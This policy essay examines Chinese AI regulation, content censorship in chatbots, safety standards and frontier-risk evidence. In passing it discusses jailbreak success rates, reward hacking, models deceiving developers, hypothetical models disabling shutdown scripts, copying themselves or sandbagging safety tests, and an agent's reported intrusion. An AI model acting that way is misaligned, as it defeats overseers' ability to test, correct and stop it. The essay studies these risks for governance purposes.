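Results also vary widely in other tests. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. In a German company's benchmark of 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Yet *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts on censored subjects. Alibaba and DeepSeek worked under the same rules, so they evidently had some choice in how to comply.

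Some political content control happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's online service, when sent 646 sensitive topics, sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Someone who downloads the model can avoid this kind of filter, but any slant from training remains.

Some slant also reaches models without any order from the CAC. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* in which several American models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. Developers everywhere train on internet text, and censorship has shaped much of what is available in Chinese. This may help explain why the non-Chinese models in Yang and colleagues' trials also slanted more answers in Chinese than in English.

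### Information security as part of public safety

Chinese officials reject the idea that political content and safety are separate subjects. According to AI Safety in China, a May 2025 government white paper placed AI among more than 20 fields in a single "big security" framework. In a commentary on the CAC's website, described by China Daily, Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher Wang Yingchun presented the Framework as having a single aim that combines national security and social stability with humanity's long-term survival.

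This argument has some merit, because what a chatbot tells millions of people is partly a matter of public safety. A false report that a dam has burst could cause a deadly panic, and incitement can lead to killings. Every jurisdiction bans some outputs. Germany, for example, punishes Holocaust denial, and the United States prohibits sexual images of children. Foreign developers' models also decline some political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about political figures and found refusals in every model it covered, though some occurred only because the model did not recognise the person.

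The argument works less well for the ban on harming the national image. Laws against incitement and false alarms aim to prevent the harm that words can cause. But an accurate account of the 1989 killings in Beijing could break the national image rule because it is accurate, and withholding that account makes nobody safer. The rule could reduce safety if it made a company reluctant to let its model discuss an industrial accident or a dangerous failure of a Chinese AI system.

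### Whether content control helps or hinders safety work

For a service that handles only text, the minimum content tests require people to check 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 questions that test refusals. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours, or a little over two weeks' work for one person. This weakens the objection that content control uses up effort developers could spend on testing for catastrophic risks.

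Keeping the lists up to date, monitoring users and retraining models cost more, but TC260 has reduced some of this burden. AI Safety in China reports that a companion standard on data labelling lowered the required share of safety labels from 30 per cent in the draft to 3 per cent in the final version, with at least 200 examples for each risk. The two kinds of work also need different skills, so someone who knows which slogans are forbidden would not otherwise be testing whether a model can escape from a sandbox.

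Content control probably diverts more attention among officials. They have written detailed instructions for finding forbidden answers, but none for finding a model that copies itself. This may be partly because there is no agreed test for self-copying, but officials could have asked for one if they had considered self-copying equally urgent.

DeepSeek shows that a developer can work closely with the authorities on content and still leave its models easy to misuse. The company helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025. In tests by NIST, its models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST belongs to a rival government, and its results do not prove that political training weakened the other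 safeguards.

In its favour, content control has given China a system for filing, testing and auditing models that few other countries have. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 generative AI services completed the filing procedure in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, plus 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Companies are used to submitting test results, and the CAC has teams that audit models. The CAC also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, during which several companies tightened their filters or their rules for collecting data.

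Zhang and colleagues propose using this process to assess dangerous capabilities as well, but adding them to the list of risks would not be enough. If TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous help on all ten and answered everything else acceptably would score 99 per cent and pass. The new risk would need its own limit, such as failure after a single dangerous answer, and testing for self-copying would require practical tasks in a sandbox.

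With those changes, the filing procedure would be an advantage, because a regulator that can already delay a launch over forbidden answers would not need a new procedure to delay one over a failed shutdown test. It would still not cover models that laboratories use only internally.

Content control may also make foreigners distrust Chinese safety standards. There is good evidence that it makes them distrust Chinese models. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an article arguing that many governments and users distrust the models because of censorship. The US State and Commerce Departments have tested how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's talking points, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. Distrust does not always stop people from using the models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside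 popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Qwen and names Airbnb and Uber among its users.

The case against the standards themselves is more indirect but plausible. A foreign regulator who learned that a model had passed with 93 per cent could not tell whether the remaining 7 per cent were insults, medical errors or accurate statements about Tibet. Separate results for each category would solve much of this, because the regulator could ignore the political ones. In SC 42, a Chinese proposal based on all 31 risks would probably fail, since many national bodies would object to a ban on harming a state's image. They would not have that reason to object to a proposal for testing whether agents stop on command.

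## Whether the rules change what developers do

China's content rules have probably changed how chatbots answer political questions. There is much less evidence that any standard has made a developer more careful about catastrophic risk. Several companies have delayed or restricted models since 2025, but they had other reasons to do so. None of the decisions described below resulted from a test of whether people could still stop a model.

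### What would count as an effect

If a rule changes what a developer does, there should be evidence beyond the company's own promises. The developer might publish results from risk tests it used to skip, hold back a model it could have sold, do better on tests run by outsiders, or pay a penalty. Delaying a release is stronger evidence than adopting a new policy because the company loses something by waiting.

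A clear improvement may have another cause. Suppose Chinese models refused 40 per cent of requests for help with a dangerous pathogen before a new standard, and 70 per cent a year later. If foreign models rose from 45 to 75 per cent over the same year, the standard probably added little. If they stayed at 45 per cent, the standard would be a plausible cause, but so would anything else that changed only in China.

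### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Comparing Chinese and foreign models requires giving them the same tests. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform does this for models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model receives a Capability Score and a Safety Score, which measures how well its safeguards work. A Risk Index summarises the danger in each area, which grows when a model becomes more capable without becoming safer.

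The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risks in all four areas. According to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the record Risk Index had risen over the year by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. These figures reflect only the riskiest model in each area, so they can hide progress by other developers. If one developer released a model with an index of 90 when the previous record was 60, the figure would rise by 50 per cent even if the other 14 developers had halved their risks.

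Results for individual model families are more useful for judging the rules. Cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early on for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, then declined. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, which is subject to the same Chinese rules. Among American models, GPT and Claude stayed low in every risk area, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok. Differences this large within each country suggest that companies' choices mattered more than national rules. China's national standard on generative AI took effect only in November 2025, so it can hardly explain the declines.

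The loss-of-control results rely partly on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI uses for its deployment limit. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Those below 50 would have failed xAI's limit if the score is the share of answers without a lie. Safeguards against misuse were also weak, with only 40 per cent of models scoring above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods.

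Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, which can embarrass them and harm their customers. A model's tendency to deceive its developer is harder to detect and fix.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In an August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version uses different tests and Concordia AI did not retest older models, some of the increase could come from the change in tests. The threshold has no legal force, so a developer whose model crosses it may keep selling it. The update is a warning about what models can do, but it contains no evidence that standards were limiting the danger.

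### Delayed and restricted models in China

The clearest change at a Chinese developer came on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run the model, for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company's reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that these safeguards screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

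Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the company writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". Within a two-hour limit, the model completed 105 of 869 tasks that required it to exploit a flaw, compared with 29 for its predecessor.

Two weeks is not long to prepare for such a model. Z.ai's models had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, about nine per project, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Many of these projects depend on volunteers. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable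 hacking models.

Moonshot chose a more lasting restriction for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks but kept general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Training a missing ability into a model is harder than removing a filter, though someone with enough data could do it.

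The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. If these are shares of tasks completed, the restrictions doubled the failure rate. The model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, so hackers who switched to it would gain ability, though less than they might have gained from the version without the restrictions.

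It is also unclear how much Moonshot's criterion required of the company. In July, British and American government testers had found Kimi K3 significantly below the best models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), so even an unrestricted successor might not have extended the frontier. The criterion will also permit more dangerous models as other developers advance.

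TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, with the same rank as the company's main AI and video divisions. The unit grew out of a data team from 2023, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. TechNode reports no explanation from ByteDance for creating it. Better data can make models safer, but the department would be stronger evidence of caution if it had the power to delay a release.

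### Testing beyond the filing requirements

The filing procedure lets a company hire an outside tester for its safety assessment instead of doing it in-house, which creates a market for testers. A company that only wants a filing number has little reason to pay for tests beyond the 31 listed risks. Testers may be reluctant to push for more, since a strict tester could lose business to a lenient one.

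Certificates can give companies a reason to do more. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invited companies to register their models for its 2026 safety evaluations. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *ChinAI #351*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A developer could show a certificate to customers who want more assurance than a filing number provides.

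Some of CAICT's tests cover dangers that the filing omits. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But the evaluations come in several categories, so a certificate for secure programming doesn't show whether a model resists shutdown. It would be useful to know how many companies choose the loss-of-control tests and how many publish a bad result.

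Z.ai and Moonshot both tested their models' ability to break into computers and published the scores, which goes beyond what the filing requires because none of the 31 risks covers hacking. CAICT had also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025, and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk, according to AI Safety in China. Testers without expertise who asked for attack programs in ordinary language obtained working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. These results may have encouraged Z.ai to be more careful with GLM-5.3, but the company did not cite them as a reason.

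Work related to loss of control is harder to interpret because it often also improves the product. Concordia AI's newsletter has covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3's internet access during several tests to stop it from cheating. A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would want the same precautions, since cheating makes test scores useless.

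### How twelve companies' frameworks score

For developers outside China, the most detailed evidence concerns what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve non-Chinese companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

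A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The table shows the gap in each area.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. On loss of control, most described open research problems instead of the safeguards the criteria called for.

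Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and caution that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. The low scores still help to explain why evidence of compliance is so scarce, because a company can break a promise to pause but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing.

#### A policy kept and weakened in the same month

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is a documented case of a company following its policy. Anthropic had not established that the model could seriously help someone make biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Its policy called for stronger protection in that situation. The company released the model with filters for dangerous questions and answers and tighter security against theft of its weights.

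Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The revised version no longer required the company to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model weights. There is a case for the change, because protecting a model from the people who run it is very difficult, but it meant that the standard the company met was easier than the previous version.

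The launch shows that a threshold can lead to real safeguards, but the revision shows how easily a company can change what crossing it requires when those requirements become burdensome. Anthropic retreated further when it later made its promise to pause depend on competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their rivals, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

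#### Penalties

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage developers from making precise promises. A lawyer reviewing a draft might prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a 60 per cent limit on self-copying, because a prosecutor could prove that the company had breached the limit.

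The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. For example, an official might confirm that a company ran all its shutdown tests without learning that the company stopped testing after 20 good results.

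China's regulators can withhold a filing number, which may be worse than a fine for a company in a hurry to launch. But that power gives developers no reason to address loss of control, because the assessment doesn't cover it.

### Competition, reputation and export controls

Export controls could also explain Moonshot's restrictions, but China published its draft controls too late to have prompted the company's decision to filter its training data. The draft, which proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities, came out a week before Moonshot announced its restrictions. Moonshot had filtered the data before or during training, which takes far longer than a week for a model with about three trillion parameters. The company may have heard about the draft earlier or expected something similar. If the controls did influence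 Moonshot, that would be an effect of state trade law rather than of TC260's standards.

Competition mostly pushes Chinese developers towards openness. When Z.ai released the weights of its previous model, GLM-5.2, its shares closed 32.8 per cent higher, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Washington had just ordered the suspension of leading American models overseas, which gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives. Delaying GLM-5.3 could therefore have hurt Z.ai commercially, which makes its safety reason more credible. But warning that a model is too dangerous to release immediately is also good advertising, especially when the model beats American ones on a hacking benchmark.

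Reputation could explain much of the rest. Baptista and Chen noted that the language of Z.ai's announcement resembled that of Anthropic's limited-access scheme for Mythos, a model capable of hacking, so Z.ai may have been following an industry example. TC260 had warned about open-weight models a year earlier, but Framework 3.0 did not come out until a month after the delay. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments, but its reported explanation mentioned neither those nor any Chinese standard.

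Public rankings also put some pressure on companies, though they can decline to take part. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, found that existential safety was the industry's weakest category. It credited companies with some work on loss of control but judged their measures inadequate to contain a sufficiently capable system.

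The evidence that a written threshold changed a decision about catastrophic risk is stronger outside China. Anthropic acted under a specific rule when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, whereas Z.ai and Moonshot referred only to their models' abilities. But Anthropic wrote that rule itself, and a company cautious enough to write it might have added the safeguards anyway. None of the three companies attributed its decision to an SC 42 standard. China has stronger evidence that a state requirement can reach a whole industry, since hundreds of services have completed the filing procedure, mainly by passing content tests.

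Neither side has evidence that its rules on loss of control have changed what developers do. Researchers could look for it by giving Chinese and foreign agents the same shutdown test before and after China's mandatory standard on agents takes effect. If agents improved in the versions sold in China but not in those the same companies sold abroad, competition and reputation would not explain the improvement well.

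## Whether good results can justify a state's authority over risk lines

Chinese officials cannot yet show that a limit on loss of control has made developers more careful, but they can cite results in other areas. For decades the Communist Party has asked people to accept its rule because it delivers growth, order and competent administration. Political scientists call acceptance on these grounds performance legitimacy. If good results can entitle a government to rule, they might also entitle a state committee to decide how much risk an AI system is allowed to pose, even though the public did not choose the committee and developers may disagree with it.

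### Performance legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber identified three sources of a ruler's legitimacy: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and impersonal laws and procedures. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, Perry argues that none of them fits present-day China. The revolution of 1911 ended the customary authority of the emperors, Mao's personal appeal ended with his death in 1976, and the rule of law has never prevailed over the rule of individuals.

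Dingxin Zhao argues in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026) that a state can claim legitimacy by appealing to the values it upholds, to a recognised process such as regular competitive elections, or to its capacity to provide public goods. Hearn (2018), in *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao's The Confucian-Legalist State*, describes the last of these as resting on the benefits that people can see they gain from submitting to a power, and notes that it is missing from Weber's scheme. The idea is old in China, where a ruler's Mandate of Heaven depended on concern for the people's welfare.

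*Performance Legitimacy*, a magazine essay in The Politic, summarises the political scientist Yuchao Zhu's account of why the party came to justify its rule by its performance. The party first relied on Marxist ideology and people's consent to the revolution. Both lost force after Mao, so the party turned to concrete goals such as growth, stability and competent government, and it has to keep persuading people that its actions benefit them. Zhu also finds that as a government grows more open, people notice its mistakes more easily, and each new achievement wins it less support.

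Zhao himself considers this kind of legitimacy fragile. In a 2009 article that The Politic quotes, he calls it "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises", and the government can face an immediate crisis when it breaks them. Holbig found in *Remaking the CCP's ideology* that some of the party's own theorists had also come to see reliance on performance as increasingly precarious and were reworking the party's ideology to compensate. *In Search of Legitimacy in Post-revolutionary China*, by Holbig and Gilley, therefore brings ideology and the quality of governance back into the explanation of legitimacy, alongside economic development.

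Economic growth can even weaken the party's claim to authority. Zeng (2014) points out that a communist party that succeeds through nearly capitalist policies has to explain why it should exist. *The Debate on Regime Legitimacy in China* reports that Chinese scholars are more pessimistic about performance legitimacy than Western scholars, and that they most often name changing values, inequality and corruption as threats.

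A party whose authority depends on good results has a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the public would blame it for one. For the same reason, it might want to keep a near miss quiet.

### Accepting an authority and having reason to

Most of this research is about why people accept a ruler. Perry warns that people can approve of leaders and their programmes without believing that those leaders have a moral right to rule. Even people who sincerely believe their leaders have that right can be mistaken.

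Popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator's authority to be justified. Suppose the residents of a valley trust the engineer who inspects the dam above them because it has never leaked. If he has never looked at the dam, their trust gives him no good claim to decide whether it is safe. A competent inspector would have a better claim, even if everyone resented him for closing the road each spring.

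Whether the public accepts a state's authority is easier to measure than whether that authority is justified. In *Beyond Performance Legitimacy*, Birney (2017) used a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 parts of China to examine what their trust in leaders depended on. Open local elections and ways to make suggestions increased trust in neighbourhood leaders, while corruption reduced trust in neighbourhood and provincial leaders. She found no evidence that procedures affected the legitimacy of the national government. National bodies would set any mandatory limit on dangerous models, so the public might accept it whether or not officials had followed a sound procedure.

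Chinese people are more favourable to AI than people in many other countries. A November 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman found that 87 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 67 per cent in Brazil, 39 per cent in Germany, 36 per cent in Britain and 32 per cent in the United States, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). Support for greater use of AI is lower. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of Chinese respondents and 17 per cent of Americans embraced it.

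Trust in a technology is weak evidence of trust in its regulator, though the two may go together. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people outside China which powers they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In Brazil, 58 per cent of those mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to do so, compared with 30 per cent of those mainly concerned. Pew found a similar pattern for China, the European Union and respondents' own countries. People who like AI may therefore trust almost any regulator, including one whose work they know nothing about.

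Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, in which 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Asked whether the government should regulate AI, 31 per cent said yes and 6 per cent said no. Jamestown calls this strong support, but almost two-thirds of the students took neither position. Elite students are also a poor guide to the whole population.

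The reported questions also have little to do with whether a state committee should decide when a model is too dangerous. A respondent may trust AI to translate a menu without endorsing TC260's judgement about models copying themselves. Perry argues that limits on free expression make it impossible to know for certain whether people consider an authoritarian government legitimate. Some people may give the answer they think is safe, and others may never have heard about the failures that would change their minds.

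### The case for letting the state decide

Good results could still justify the state's authority in a way that opinion polls cannot. According to a familiar argument in political philosophy, an authority deserves obedience if people would act better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For AI, the state would meet this condition if developers caused less harm under its limits than under limits they set themselves.

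There are good reasons to expect a state to set risk lines well. It can draw on specialists such as Zhou Bowen, the chairman of TC260's AI working group. Its leaders can plan beyond the next election or product launch. It also has no model to sell, so it can judge each developer's product without a stake in its success.

The most important advantage of state authority is that it can bind competing firms at the same time. Five Chinese developers might each accept a six-month delay if the other four did too, but none of them can make the others wait, and a voluntary agreement would fail as soon as one firm broke it. A regulator that controls filing numbers could hold up all five public launches on the same day. Within one country, this would solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

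Research on China's economy supports part of this case. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* attributes the country's success to the state's ability to change course when a policy has bad unintended effects. The state must correct mistakes quickly because its legitimacy depends on performance, and it can do so because it is highly autonomous. A regulator that worked the same way could tighten a limit on AI systems copying themselves without waiting for developers' consent.

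But each advantage has a limit. The people who know most about a new model usually work for its developer, so the regulator depends on what they disclose. Leaders may plan for decades, while the officials who carry out the plan move to other posts within a few years. A Chinese risk line does not bind an American laboratory. A state that wants to lead the world in AI has an interest in its developers' success as a group, even if it favours no particular developer.

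A mistaken limit also does more harm when it binds every developer. If five developers set their own thresholds for self-copying and one sets its threshold too high, at 90 per cent, the error affects only that company's models. If the state makes 90 per cent the national limit, all five may build models that can escape. The power to impose a limit is valuable only if the limit is good, and a regulator would cite its record as evidence that it is.

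### What ten clean years can show

A government can observe economic growth every quarter, and a food safety agency can count people with food poisoning, so people can use these records to judge their performance. When a regulator prevents an AI catastrophe, there is nothing to count because the catastrophe did not happen.

Suppose a careless regulator allows a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, while a careful one allows 0.1 per cent. The careless regulator has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the careful one has about a 99 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰). Both will probably have a clean record, even though the careless one runs ten times the annual risk.

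Suppose that a citizen does not know which kind of regulator the country has and gives each a 50 per cent chance. After ten clean years, the chance that the regulator is the careful one rises only to 0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.904), or about 52 per cent. The citizen would need about 325 clean years to be 95 per cent sure. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. One or more within the first ten years would make it 91 per cent likely that the regulator was careless, but that is too harmful a way to find out.

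Even this calculation overstates how much the record shows, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Ten years without incident, before any model could copy itself, are almost no evidence about how a regulator will handle self-copying models.

The objection applies equally to developers that ask for trust because they have never caused a disaster. If ten companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of causing one every year, about nine would go a decade without doing so, provided that a disaster at one company didn't put the others out of business. The objection applies less to a consensus body such as SC 42, because its claim to authority rests mainly on its voting rules.

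A record is more useful if it includes near misses, which should be more common than catastrophes. An example would be a model that disables its shutdown script in a laboratory but fails to reach an outside network. The table uses an assumed ratio of 100 independent near misses to each catastrophe.

| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% |
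| Chance of ten years without a catastrophe | 99% | 90% |
| Average number of near misses in ten years | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of three or fewer near misses in ten years | 98% | 1% |

Counting near misses could therefore distinguish the two regulators within a decade, whereas counting catastrophes could not. Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for AI, and it may change as models improve. More importantly, the method works only if developers and officials report what they find. If nine out of ten near misses under the careless regulator stayed secret, its published record would look just like the careful regulator's.

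### Officials who are judged by growth

Officials have their own reasons to relax a limit or avoid reporting problems. FPRI (2024), an American think tank, describes a Chinese personnel system that sets local officials goals for outcomes and leaves them considerable freedom in how to meet them. Their superiors have trouble monitoring them and have often decided promotions without accurate information.

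Suppose a provincial official expects a promotion review in three years, and a local developer's new model has ignored two of 100 shutdown commands. Delaying the launch would deprive the province of jobs and tax revenue that the official's superiors can see this year. If launching carried a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of reaching the review without one would be 97 per cent. The official could also justify a quick launch by quoting the Framework, which makes innovation the first priority.

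If national leaders responded by adding safety to officials' targets, an official who reported five failed shutdown tests might look worse than a neighbour who reported none, even if the neighbour's developers ran no tests. A target would help more if it rewarded officials for finding problems, for instance by counting the tests that outside experts had repeated and confirmed.

Other governments and companies share this weakness. An elected minister may want an AI company's new jobs before the next election, and a chief executive may want a launch before a stock-market listing. These incentives undermine the claim that a state automatically takes a longer view than a company.

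### Early reporting of COVID-19

The first weeks of the COVID-19 epidemic show how a state can lose time when bad news threatens the officials who receive it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat group about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Four days later police reprimanded him for spreading what they called false statements. For much of the first half of January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings, Wuhan's health authorities reported no new cases.

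On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, who led the national government's expert team, publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. The authorities locked down Wuhan three days later. The mayor then told state television that a local government could release such information only after authorisation.

If infections doubled every five days, an outbreak would become 16 times larger in the nearly three weeks between 31 December and 20 January. A model that copied itself to rented servers might spread much faster.

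After SARS, China tried to prevent this kind of failure by building an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. But when doctors in Wuhan began to see unusual cases, local officials still influenced what went into the system. A mandatory reporting system for AI incidents could fail in the same way if the people who had to report an incident expected to be punished for it.

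AI incidents would in some respects be easier to hide than epidemics, which fill hospitals and leave patients' families to talk. A failed shutdown test may leave only a log file that a dozen employees can read. If the developer keeps the result from the provincial internet office, or the office plays it down, the CAC may approve the model without knowing that anything went wrong.

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that the early failure was mainly local and that the national government acted forcefully once it had the facts. Central investigators later found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it. Many democratic governments also reacted slowly in early 2020, although their newspapers were free to report what was happening. But the national government could not act without the facts, and the people who had them first had reason to fear passing them on.

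Companies can also be slow to disclose bad news. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities about its agent's June intrusion until September 2026. It may have discovered the intrusion late rather than concealed it, but either way outsiders had to wait for the company to report it.

### How the Chinese state gathers complaints

The best reply to the charge of suppression is that the party looks for certain kinds of bad news. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) describes a system in which leaders keep the power to decide but let others influence them through argument. Leaders have practical reasons to allow this, since commands work badly in a complex society and a government that hears about a grievance early may be able to settle it before people organise a protest.

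*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) gives many examples. The Beijing government was receiving more than a thousand petitions a day. In 2005, the city of Wenling began consulting a nearly random selection of residents about its budget, and the practice became permanent. In Haining, petitioners could choose a citizens' jury from a pool of 100 people, including ordinary residents, local deputies and lawyers. The jurors voted on whether a complaint was legitimate or an agency had done its job, and the city had to release the result immediately.

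These practices spread widely. He and Warren counted 193 official documents on public hearings in 2001 and 1,833 in 2010, after which the number settled at around 1,500 a year. In one county in Jilin province, citizens' juries substantially reduced the number of petitioners, although scholars disagree about whether public deliberation generally has this effect. Together with the research on how the state corrects failed economic policies, these findings are good evidence that an authoritarian government can learn from the people it governs.

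The state learns mainly about harms that people have already noticed. A farmer knows when a local government has taken his land, and a customer may know that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Neither can complain that a model deliberately underperformed on a safety test. The state also has a reputation for correcting its policies quickly, but it does so after seeing their bad effects. That may be soon enough when a subsidy fails, but it may be too late if nobody can switch a model off.

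The engineers who run the tests are the people who could complain in time. China could let them report a failed shutdown test to national regulators without going through their employer or the province, and protect them from dismissal and prosecution. Independent researchers could then repeat the tests and publish the number of near misses. With these measures, a good record would begin to support the state's claim to authority, because people could tell whether it was complete.

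The party would have to allow criticism of a kind it usually controls. According to He and Warren, officials choose the subjects for public deliberation, keep most of it local and try to stop it spreading to topics they have not approved. These limits can change. In 2005, participants at a Beijing workshop dismissed a proposal for citizens' juries on petitions as too idealistic because officials regarded the subject as close to national security, but within about ten years several local governments were running such juries. Reports of models that resist shutdown would be harder to allow, since they concern national security more directly and could embarrass companies that the state wants to succeed.

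## Who takes part and who can object

Anyone who thinks a proposed safety limit is too loose can send TC260 a comment before the limit takes effect. SC 42 takes comments through national standards bodies, and neither committee has to make its responses public.

| Question | Chinese national standard from TC260 | SC 42 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it? | Anyone may suggest one, but only a government department can apply for a mandatory one | National bodies, the secretariat, other committees and liaison organisations |
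| Who drafts it? | State institutes, Chinese companies and universities | Experts, most of whom national bodies appoint |
| Who may comment? | Anyone, normally for at least 60 days | National bodies, which may consult people at home |
| Who sees the replies to objections? | The officials who approve the standard | All national bodies |
| Who can overturn the result? | SAC and the responsible departments | National bodies, by vote or appeal |

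### Who writes TC260's drafts

WG9, TC260's AI working group, had 89 member organisations in April 2026. On 12 and 13 May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second plenary and discussed 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Either membership had more than doubled in six weeks or many attendees were guests.

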